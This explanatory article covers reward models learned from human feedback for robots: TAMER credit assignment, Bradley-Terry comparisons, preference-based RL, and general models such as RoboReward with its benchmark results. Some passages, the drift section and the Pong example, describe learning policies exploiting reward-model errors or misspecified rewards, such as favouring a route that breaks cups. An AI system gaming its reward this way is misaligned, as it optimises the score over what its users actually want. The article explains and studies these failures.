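# Reward models learned from human feedback as stand-ins for a robot's absent teacher

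## Why a robot needs a stand-in for its teacher

In robotics, a reward model is a learned function that predicts how a person would score a robot's behavior. Engineers train it on judgments people have already given. The robot can then keep learning from the model's predictions when those people are absent.

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) uses the example of a home robot learning to put away dishes to argue for caution when nobody is watching. Suppose the owner spends ten minutes with a two-button remote, pressing "good" when a cup lands on the shelf and "bad" when the gripper knocks a plate. Researchers call this evaluative feedback. Then the owner leaves for work. The dishwasher is still half full, the robot is still clumsy with bowls, and nobody will press either button until evening. Unless the robot stops learning until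 then, it needs something to score its attempts in the owner's place, and a model of the morning's button presses is the obvious candidate.

### Reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. At each moment it is in some state, which covers where its joints are, what its gripper holds, and where the dishes are. It takes an action, such as moving the gripper five centimeters to the left, and receives a reward, a single number that rates the step, as it enters a new state. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The main difference from imitation learning, where a person demonstrates the task and the robot copies it, is that nobody tells the robot which action would have been right.

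Judging each step by its own reward would be a mistake. Lifting a cup out of the dishwasher may earn nothing, yet no cup reaches the shelf without it. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next step, $r_1$ is the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next step's reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally, however far away they are. The same action does not always have the same result, so the goal of training is to raise the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

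The choice of reward values can change which behavior a robot learns. Suppose a cup on the shelf earns 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot has a careful route that takes five steps and a hasty one that takes three but breaks one cup in ten. The careful route has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The hasty route returns 0.9², or 0.81, when it works and 0 when the cup breaks, for an average of about 0.73, so training will favor it. If breaking a cup instead earns −10, the hasty route's average drops to about −0.08, and training will favor the careful route. Only the reward has changed. An owner who forgot to include breakage in the reward would get a robot that breaks a tenth of the cups because doing so maximizes its return.

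### Where the reward would come from

In chess, the rules supply the reward, since a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In a simulator, the program stores the position of every object, so an engineer can compute whether the cup is on the shelf. A robot in a real kitchen has no rules that score its work and no ready-made record of where every object is.

Traditionally, people give a robot a formula for scoring its behavior. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of this approach with a self-driving car. Travel time is easy to put in a formula, but safe driving is not, and an aggressive driver and a defensive one would want different formulas anyway. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point that a household robot can calculate the distance between two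 objects from their positions but needs some other kind of evidence to judge cleanliness. A robot can make all the right motions for washing a cup and still put it back on the shelf dirty.

Even the positions are harder to obtain outside a simulator. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that rewards computed from the state of the task suit simulations and laboratories full of sensors. In ordinary rooms, measurements of that state are often noisy or incomplete, and sometimes unavailable.

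Grasping is the standard exception, according to another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), because a robot can detect for itself whether it is holding something. That is why early projects in which robots gathered their own training data concentrated on grasping. A factory station that handles one part, with a sensor in the right place, can presumably detect success nearly as well. In other cases, somebody has to supply the reward. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), this has usually meant that either people label each recorded attempt by hand or engineers tune a complicated, brittle formula until it more or less works.

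The owner of a dish-stacking robot is not going to write formulas, so neither option suits them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) expected that there would probably be no defined measure of performance when an end user trains a service robot. In that case, the owner's approval is the only definition of the task.

Human approval also gives a robot more information than a bare success signal. Zhang and colleagues point out that a signal at the end of a task shows whether the robot finished, but not which movements helped and which undid earlier progress. A person who is watching can respond partway through. Knox and colleagues add that the person already has some idea of where a movement will lead, so one press of a button can convey a judgment about the movement's long-term effect. Their TAMER framework learns from these signals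 of approval and disapproval.

### Why the teacher is not there

A robot in training usually makes too many attempts for a person to stay beside it and judge each one, however good people are at judging. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each training run on a simulated drawer-opening task 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in total. At one attempt a minute, a person would need 84 hours to judge a single run. Some tasks take far less time. Gao and colleagues cite real robots that learned assembly and cable routing in under an hour, but those robots got their rewards automatically. On real hardware, every attempt also takes equipment time and often human effort, because a failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue.

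Less demanding kinds of feedback only partly reduce the burden of teaching. In comparison-based learning, a person chooses the better of two attempts, which is often easier than demonstrating the task. But Bıyık explains in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that each choice conveys little information, so the robot may need many more rounds of interaction than it would need demonstrations. He considers that impractical for non-expert users. Habibian and colleagues similarly conclude that training in which a person supplies a reward at every turn soon takes too long to be practical.

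People also can't do the job equally well for hours at a time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, uneven response times and labor costs among the drawbacks of training in which a human operator watches the robot and takes over the controls when it gets stuck. The paper's system replaces the operator's corrections with automatic ones taken from a single demonstration, but people still annotated the rewards by hand, marking success or failure. Knox and colleagues write that human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

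A robot also stays in use long after its lessons end. An owner might teach it for an afternoon and then expect it to work for years. Bıyık expects that robots in homes, hospitals, farms and factories will have to keep adapting as conditions change, but Faulkner and colleagues think a person is unlikely to be constantly available over such a long period.

### Three degrees of absence

How much a robot must rely on its reward model depends on how absent the teacher is. In the mildest case, the teacher's attention only lapses for a while, as when the robot's owner goes into the next room for twenty minutes and can correct any mistakes on returning. The robot still has to detect the lapse. When no button press arrives, the owner may be satisfied or may be on the phone, and a model that counts silence as approval will learn something false if the owner is on the phone. Faulkner and colleagues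 define attention as watching the robot and keeping aware of its actions, and for simplicity they assume that the robot always has correct information about the teacher's attention. A robot in a real kitchen would have to infer attention from noisy cues such as where the owner is facing.

A teacher may also leave for good. Knox and colleagues describe a setup in which a person trains the agent and then leaves, after which the model of that person's approval stays fixed and a reinforcement learning algorithm takes over. Any errors in the model at that point become permanent. If the person only judged how the robot handled cups, the model's scores for handling knives are extrapolated from cups, and no later feedback will correct them.

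Finally, the robot may never have had a teacher of its own. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on recordings of many different robots. It takes a video of an attempt and the written instruction, and returns a score from 1 to 5 for progress on the task. *Robometer* (2026) presents another model meant to work across tasks and robot bodies, which scores progress frame by frame. Such models could let a robot start learning in a new kitchen before its owner has given any feedback.

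The people who performed, labeled or checked the recordings behind such scores don't know the owner. Their judgments may be a good guide to what "put the cup on the shelf" means to most people, but they don't show that a particular owner wants all the handles to point left. Unless the instruction mentions handles, the model can't take that preference into account. So a general model can fail to match a particular household's preferences from the first day.

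### Drift and its three sources

Drift is a growing gap between what the reward model scores highly and what the people it stands in for would approve. It can arise because the model changes, but a frozen model also drifts when the robot's behavior or the person's wishes change. These three sources call for different remedies, and an owner who comes home to cups on the wrong shelf may be unable to tell which one caused the mistake.

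The robot may have reached a situation that nobody judged. Suppose all the owner's presses concerned sturdy mugs, which earned approval when the robot gripped them firmly around the middle, and then a wine glass turns up in the dishwasher. The model has learned only from mugs, so it may well give the firm grip a high score. Some of this is unavoidable even when the objects stay the same, because the robot does new things as its policy improves, while the recorded judgments cover only what it did as a beginner. Gao and colleagues accordingly warn that accuracy on existing records does not make a reward model reliable once training drives the policy into new states. The error here comes from missing data, and a few judgments about wine glasses would probably remove much of it.

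Training can also steer the policy toward the reward model's errors, and every learned model has some. A reward model that overrates one kind of behavior in a hundred gives about one bad grade in a hundred when it scores a fixed set of recordings. But a policy in training shifts toward whatever scores well, so the overrated behavior becomes more common each round and may crowd out the behavior people wanted. Luo and colleagues describe a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer, so those two scores don't teach a policy to prefer the correct drawer. This can happen even in familiar scenes. A check against old recordings can easily miss the problem, because the overrated behavior may have been rare when people made them.

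The human may also change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes that people who watch an agent learn often reward it for trying at first and expect results later, so the same behavior earns a good score early on and a bad one afterward. People's tastes change too. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this narrower phenomenon "preference drift" and mentions a user whose favorite drink has changed. A robot with an outdated model of that user would keep fetching the old drink. Bıyık adds that people's preferences shift partly through their interactions with the AI system itself, so a robot's own behavior can make its model of its owner obsolete.

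A reward model can also be wrong when the owner's standard has not changed. For example, the owner may have pressed "good" because the robot put a cup down quietly, while the model learned to reward the shelf it was put on. This error is present from the start, but its consequences grow as the policy comes to depend on it, and the robot will put more and more cups on a shelf the owner never cared about. Collecting more presses that are ambiguous in the same way may not help. When the owner's taste has changed, old judgments don't help either, because they are out of date. In both cases, somebody has to ask the owner again.

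## How human judgments become a reward model

When a person presses a button to give a robot feedback, the robot receives one number and the time of the press, but a reward model has to score every action the robot might take, including actions in situations where nobody gave feedback. Researchers mostly build such models in one of two ways. In the first, a person approves or disapproves while the robot works, and the model learns to predict those judgments. In the second, a person compares recorded attempts, and the model learns scores that would explain the person's choices.

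### Sharing out a button press

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, became the standard system for learning from approval. Knox and Stone (2008) pointed out from the start, in *TAMER*, that an agent (any robot or program that learns by acting) could continue without its trainer by choosing the actions the trainer would probably have rewarded. The system has three parts. The first identifies which recent actions the trainer's feedback refers to, the second fits a model of the trainer's approval, and the third uses that model to choose actions.

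The timing problem arises because people respond late. By the time the owner has seen a cup land and pressed "good", the robot may be two or three steps further on. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, handle this by treating the delay as a matter of probability. They assume that each press is about a single step, and they give each recent step a credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

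$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the probability distribution of the person's delay, and step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. The credits for one press add up to 1. Anything in the last 0.2 seconds gets no credit, because people don't react that fast. For a simulated car whose steps lasted about 0.15 seconds, the assumed delay was equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A step that ran from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the press gets a credit of 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The next step gets only 0.25, because a third of it falls in the last 0.2 seconds.

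Suppose the dish robot lifts a cup over the shelf, lowers it and opens its gripper, and the owner then presses "good" once, which is worth +1. The delay distribution might assign 0.3 of that press to lifting the cup, 0.5 to lowering it and 0.2 to opening the gripper. In the version of TAMER that researchers later used on a physical robot, each step becomes a training example labeled with its share of the press. If the owner presses "good" again a moment later and 0.4 of that press falls on opening the gripper, the label for that step rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

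The 2009 version makes one combined correction instead. Suppose the model predicts an approval of 0 for opening the gripper, 0.4 for lowering the cup and 0.2 for lifting it. Its prediction for the press is the credit-weighted average, 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is 0.74 too low. The algorithm raises all three predictions in proportion to their credit. With a separate parameter for each step and a learning rate of 0.1, they would rise by about 0.015, 0.037 and 0.022.

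Sharing out presses like this mixes the owner's approval with uncertainty about which action the press was for. Opening the gripper got a label of only 0.2 because the press was less likely to be about it than about lowering the cup, not because the owner liked it less. The effect of this uncertainty should mostly average out over many presses with slightly different timing, but an owner who presses ten times and leaves for work has given the robot few presses to average over.

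### Predicting approval and acting on it

The labeled steps are ordinary training data, so any regression method that can be updated as new presses arrive will work. The method learns a function $\hat{R}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's approval for taking action $a$ in state $s$, even in states the trainer never saw.

Knox and Stone designed TAMER to update only after a button press. This prevents an owner's absence from being counted as satisfaction, but it also discards anything an attentive owner may have meant by staying silent.

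To act, a TAMER agent looks up the predicted approval of each available action and takes the highest:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{R}(s,a')$$

In the terms of the previous section, this is a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone can ignore later reward because they assume each press already reflects the trainer's view of what an action will lead to.

Because the agent only takes the action with the highest predicted approval, the predictions only need to rank the actions correctly, even if their values are inaccurate. The agent also doesn't need to try things at random, because if it keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, the predicted approval for that action falls until another action ranks higher. This works less well when the trainer doesn't know about the best action, since nobody will steer the robot toward it.

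A short-sighted agent needs a lot of teaching. Knox, Stone and Breazeal observe in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that its trainer has to convey the correct behavior in every context, such as turning left at a particular corner, and can't simply reward arrival at the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) later introduced VI-TAMER, a version that plans many steps ahead.

### From Tetris to a physical robot

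In the first test, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Five were well versed in artificial intelligence, and four had no computer science background. Each agent represented the board as 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the count of covered holes, and modeled approval as a weighted sum of the changes in those numbers. Trainers practiced for two runs, and the third run counted. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines.

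The agent trained on human approval learned quickly but reached a low limit, while programs that taught themselves took far longer to start improving and then played much better. In the comparison by Knox and Stone, the closest rival cleared 5 lines in its third game and reached its peak of 50 after 120 games. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better players by trial and selection, had learned nothing by game 500 but was clearing 586,103 lines a game by game 3,000. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not train the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the agent's low limit was due more to their simple way of updating the model than to the trainers.

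The result was similar but weaker in a task where a simulated car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. Nineteen people each trained an agent. On average, these agents did better than a self-taught agent tuned for fast learning. They also beat a self-taught agent tuned for results over twenty attempts, but only for the first five attempts, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best trainers beat every self-taught agent, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for twenty attempts.

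In 2013 Knox and colleagues moved TAMER to a physical robot, Nexi, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nexi had wheels and could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. Its model of approval used two measurements, the distance and the angle to an object that the trainer could move around the room. The trainer pressed one button on a presentation remote for +1 and another for −1. To predict approval for an action, the robot averaged the labels from the most similar situations in which it had already tried that action, shrinking labels from less similar situations toward zero. Knox and colleagues taught it five behaviors with the same algorithm, changing only the feedback and how they moved the object.

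| Behavior | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite way | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
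| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These times come from one trainer, the study's first author, who had designed the system. The trainer taught "go to" first, and the other four benefited from half a day's extra practice and a better teaching strategy. An owner teaching a new robot would probably need closer to the time in the first row, or longer.

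Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer and the robot had different information about what was happening. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it switched actions, so the trainer's press could be credited to the wrong action. More often, the object had moved out of range of the tracking cameras. The robot kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer judged its behavior against the real one, so feedback that was right for what the trainer saw could be wrong for what the robot recorded. Knox and colleagues lengthened the steps and added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

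### Late, missing and mistaken feedback

Nexi's trainer was attentive and stayed to the end. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested less ideal trainers. They wrote programs that simulated human observers, so they could vary one defect at a time, and used them to train agents in two small grid worlds, a maze and a taxi game. In the maze, the simulated observer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 for any other move. Some observers answered up to two steps late, some answered only part of the time, and some stopped for good after 30 attempts.

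Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two models. One predicts human feedback, as in TAMER. The other is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns from the environment's own reward how much reward an action will bring in the long run. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a') + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a')\right]$$

$\hat{Q}$ is the long-run prediction and $\hat{H}$ is the predicted human feedback. Both weights start at 1, but $\alpha_h$ is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.37, and the human's influence eventually disappears.

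The simplest alternative adds the human's +1 or −1 to the environment's reward. With prompt feedback, that agent beat one with no human help, but it lost this advantage when feedback was late. Sparse feedback slowed every method and hurt Deep TAMER the most. Deep TAMER is a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from human feedback alone. When the feedback stopped after 30 attempts, it stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving.

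Arakawa and colleagues' method was robust in these tests, as they claim, but it kept improving because it still received a reward from the maze for reaching the goal. The dish robot has no second source of reward, so Deep TAMER's stagnation is the relevant result for it.

A small car robot learned to get through a physical maze even though some of its feedback was wrong. A camera watched a person's face, and a classifier counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. This was a demonstration, not a controlled comparison, and the car also had the maze's own reward, but learning can survive such errors if they are random. If 15% of the labels flip at random, a good action still averages 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70 and a bad one −0.70, so their order is unchanged. Errors that aren't random won't average out, so a person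 who frowns in concentration whenever the robot does something delicate might teach it to avoid delicate work.

### Two buttons or an eleven-point scale

Unlike a good-or-bad rating, a numerical scale can distinguish a good attempt from an excellent one, but researchers have often avoided scales because they expected people to use them inconsistently. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this with 90 online workers who watched a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each three-second clip good or bad, and half gave it a whole number from 0 to 10. Each worker rated 100 clips twice, without being told that the clips repeated.

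People with two buttons gave a clip the same rating the second time in 76.3% of cases. People with the scale repeated their exact score only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. Random scores would fall within two points of each other about 40% of the time, and random button presses would match 50% of the time, so the scale's consistency compares fairly well with the buttons'. Both groups took just under half an hour.

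The main problem with the scale is that people use it differently. After correcting for the number of tests, the average person using the scale had a significantly different rating pattern from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for people using two buttons. Some people give a 6 as praise and others as a complaint. TAMER does poorly when no score is negative, probably because an action that earns any positive score will rank above actions the robot hasn't tried, whose predicted approval is still zero. Subtracting 5 from every score helps only if people treat 5 as neutral.

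Yu and colleagues therefore built a filter called STEADY. It sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as approval and the low group as disapproval, and weights each score by where it falls within its group. They trained one TAMER model per participant and ran each model ten times on the real robot. On a measure of success that ran from −50 to 14, models trained on filtered scores averaged 4.22 points higher than those trained on good-or-bad ratings and 5.12 points higher than those trained on raw scores. A scale does give a robot more useful detail than good-or-bad ratings, but the robot has to learn how its owner uses the numbers before it can benefit.

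### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons avoid the calibration problem because raters don't need to agree on what a score of 6 means, but the model then has to infer scores from their choices.

Most systems do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of attempt A, and $R_B$ the same sum for attempt B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

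$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The formula assumes that people judge an attempt by its total reward, which is debatable.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is

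$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the attempt the person chose})$$

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 2.0 for one attempt at shelving a cup and 1.2 for another. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that the owner will prefer the first attempt with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69%. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the owner does prefer the first attempt, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the owner prefers the second. Training widens the difference when the owner agrees with the model and narrows it when the owner disagrees. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the answer that did not occur. This is 0.31 when the owner agrees and 0.69 when the owner disagrees, so less expected answers change the model more.

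The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same 69%. The model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a positive score doesn't mean that anyone approved.

### The loop of 2017

Robots could learn from comparisons before 2017, but only in fairly simple settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. The policy made attempts in the simulator, and a person compared pairs of short clips from them. The system refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, and the policy trained on the new scores, producing more attempts to compare. These steps ran in parallel, so the robot kept practicing between answers.

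Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they couldn't compare them, which removed the pair from the training data. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. In the example above, that lowers the predicted 69% to about 67%. It also keeps the predicted probability of any answer from getting close to zero.

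The system fitted several reward models to different samples of the person's answers, then showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than showing random pairs, even though it seems an obvious way to save the person's time.

With 700 human answers, which take less than an hour to give, the simulated robots came close to the performance of robots trained on the ground-truth reward in all eight robotics tasks. A one-legged simulated robot also learned a task with no ready-made reward. It learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in under an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the backflips with a joystick, and it isn't clear how to write a reward formula for them. However, the researchers judged the backflips themselves, and each benchmark task had only one run with real human answers, so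 the results are better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

Christiano and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and stopped updating the reward model after that, performance was much worse. In the video game Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. This happened because the policy had drifted beyond the behavior that the comparisons covered. In a separate test on the robotics tasks, models fitted to comparisons worked much better than models fitted to numerical scores, even though the scores in that test were exact. This was probably because the size of the true reward varied a lot between clips, and it is easier to predict which clip is better than by how much.

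### Getting more from fewer answers

An owner won't answer 700 questions about every chore, but a robot can reduce the number it needs by also learning from attempts nobody judged. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues introduced a method for this called REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics). Using every step the robot has taken, and without human input, a network first learns to turn the current state and action into a compact list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next. A small final layer, trained on the human comparisons, then turns the list into a reward.

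Ideally, actions with similar results have similar lists. If the owner has objected to the robot dropping a cup, the model may then also give a low score to nudging one off the counter, because both actions leave a cup on the floor.

In simulated walking tasks, the results roughly supported the claim by REED's inventors that it needs only a tenth of the labels. The clearest case was a four-legged robot. With 50 labels, REED reached 65% of the performance of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, reached 56% with 500. For a two-legged walker the figures were 66% and 74%, so using fewer labels meant somewhat worse performance. Gains were smaller in manipulation, which is closer to putting away dishes. In a simulated button-pressing task, the better of REED's two variants raised performance from 37% to 49% with 2,500 labels but made no difference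 with 10,000. The other variant failed altogether, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to how similar one moment looks to the next in such tasks.

None of those labels came from people. A script chose whichever of two clips had the higher true reward, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether scripted labels can replace human ones in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using REED's method on three tasks with a simulated walker. For each pair of clips, they used the majority view of 50 people. Policies trained on human and scripted answers did about equally well until the last of ten rounds of questions, after which the human-trained policies fell behind. On the standing task, the human-trained policies averaged 61% of the ground-truth policy's performance, compared with 96% for those trained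 on scripted answers. On the walking task, the averages were 80% and 91%.

People taught better than the script at the beginning, when the walker was flailing, but had more trouble once the clips all looked nearly right. This suggests that label savings measured with scripted teachers will be too optimistic for the end of training. A household robot would also have one owner to ask instead of a panel of 50.

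### Asking what is better about it

Another way to learn more from each answer is to ask people to judge one quality at a time. Suppose one robot picks up a slice of toast with its gripper fingers and gets it onto the plate, and another uses the spatula as it should but drops the toast. People will disagree about which attempt is better overall, and the same person might answer differently if asked again. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare the two attempts separately on speed, hygiene, smoothness or whatever else they care about.

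A single reward model takes the video and the name of a quality and scores the video on that quality. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss above once for each quality the person judged. Because the name is ordinary text and the model builds on a pretrained vision-language model, "fast" and "speed" need not be separate categories. The policy then trains on past attempts, each with its scores written into the instruction, so it learns what hygienic and unhygienic attempts look like. The user can then get good behavior by asking for high scores in the instruction.

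On four tasks with a real robot arm (placing a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table), this method beat the next-best one by an average of 38 percentage points. Robots trained only on success or failure learned to put the plates in the right place but often dropped them there. Results in simulation were more mixed. On one task, policies trained on the same number of single overall preferences did about as well, with 79% success against 84% for the new method. On another, the new method combined behaviors it had only seen separately by placing a part quickly on the right-hand peg, although all its fast examples used the left-hand one.

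People wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, so this freedom was tested less widely than the title suggests. In that task, 295 pairs of attempts produced 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. The researchers supplied the criteria for the other three real-robot tasks. Each judgment was about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because people watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. But with about five judgments per pair, a pair would still take nearly three times as long as a single overall choice.

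Splitting up the judgment also leaves the trade-off between criteria undecided. People say which attempt was faster and which was cleaner, but not how much dirt they would accept for more speed. Torne and colleagues leave that to whoever sets the target scores when the robot is running, and list choosing those scores automatically as future work.

### Choosing between presses and comparisons

To give approval signals, the owner has to be present, watch the robot at the speed it moves, respond within about a second, and see the same situation that the robot's sensors record. Comparisons can be made later, because the robot can save its attempts for the owner to judge a few seconds at a time. But comparisons need at least two recorded attempts at a similar task, and after a mistake such as knocking over a glass, the robot would ideally get feedback before it tries again.

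Button presses and comparisons also let people express different things. A press can mean that something was bad in itself. If both attempts in a pair end with a broken cup, the owner can pick the less bad one or call it a tie, but neither answer records that both were unacceptable. A press also roughly marks the moment it refers to, while a comparison covers a whole clip, so the part that mattered has to be inferred. But an owner with two buttons would press "good" for two decent attempts, without indicating which was better. A comparison records that preference, which matters more as the robot improves, even though people then find the comparisons harder.

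Neither two-button choices nor answers on a scale reliably record how much the person cares. Buttons record only which option the person chose, and scale answers need correcting for each person's habits. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large difference in reward means only that people consistently choose one option over the other. If an owner slightly prefers cup handles to point left and always chooses accordingly, the best-fitting difference keeps growing and can become as large as the one between a shelved cup and a smashed one. The allowance for random answers and other limits on the model restrain this growth, but they don't distinguish trivial preferences from important ones.

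The records also mostly omit the person's reasons. Named criteria help, since "quieter" is a better clue than "good", but they cover only what somebody thought to mention. The records don't show when a judgment stops applying either, such as when the robot moves from mugs to wine glasses.

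## General reward models trained on recordings from many robots

Each reward model described so far learned a single task from judgments about that task. An owner who had taught a robot to shelve cups would have to start again for cutlery. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began building general reward models that need no teaching from the owner. These models take camera images of an attempt and a written instruction, and return a score for how well the attempt fits the instruction.

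Most general reward models start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. It can already recognize a cup and a shelf and can interpret, to some extent, a phrase like "on the top shelf". The simplest approach is to use such a model without further training. Zhang and colleagues' TOPReward asks the model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. They regard these scores as a rough guide, not a calibrated measure of progress. Other developers train the model further on recordings of robots.

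Public robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations in which a person steered the robot through the task, which is what a robot needs to learn by imitation. A reward model trained only on successes has little basis for giving less than the top score. Developers therefore have to find or create examples of failure, and how they do so largely determines what the scores mean.

### RoboReward's score from 1 to 5

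Lee and colleagues released RoboReward in January 2026. They first used a simulated robot arm to test which kind of score a reward model should predict. They trained models to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five steps, then used each kind of score to train the arm on three tasks. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the ground-truth reward, while the learned success signal did much worse. They chose the five-step scale because people can label it more consistently than a continuous one.

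An attempt gets a 1 if nothing relevant to the instruction has changed by the end, and a 2 if there is a small but insufficient change. It gets a 3 if it makes good progress but misses a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 if it misses one minor requirement, and a 5 if it meets them all. Only the final state counts, so a robot that slams a cup onto the shelf after four failed grasps gets the same 5 as one that sets it down gently on the first try.

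Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues assigned a score of 5 to every demonstration they used. To create examples with lower scores, they kept the video and changed the instruction. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, described the video and planned instructions that the robot's behavior would fall short of by different amounts. Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them against the scoring rules. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 with its original instruction, partial credit if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on the shelf, and a 1 if it is changed to cleaning the pot. Lee and colleagues also created failures by keeping the original instruction and ending the video early, such as before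 the pepper reaches the pot.

People scored only part of the data. In RoboArena, a project for testing robot policies in real rooms, evaluators write their own tasks and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to a five-level scale. RoboArena supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about one in six.

Adding manufactured failures to the training data cut the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 1.45 points to 0.85 on the test set. The error hardly changed on the RoboArena part of the test, because real failures scored by people had already taught the model to recognize failure on the one type of robot they came from, but not on others.

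### A benchmark for 22 models

The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. It measures a model's accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. A model that gives a 3 to an attempt labeled 5 has an error of 2 on that attempt.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, most of them general vision-language models available in late 2025. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69 and the full GPT-5 at 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for reasoning about robots, came eleventh at 0.91, and the weakest model was off by 1.61. Accuracy also varied a lot across robots and rooms. The larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 points on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels.

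The ranking is somewhat suspect because GPT-5 mini was used to help produce and check the labels. GPT-5 mini beat both the larger GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2, whose error was 0.89. On the RoboArena attempts, which people originally scored, GPT-5 mini's error rose to 0.86, slightly worse than that of a much smaller open model not trained on robot rewards. RoboReward also came first on those attempts, so its lead probably doesn't depend on the shared labels.

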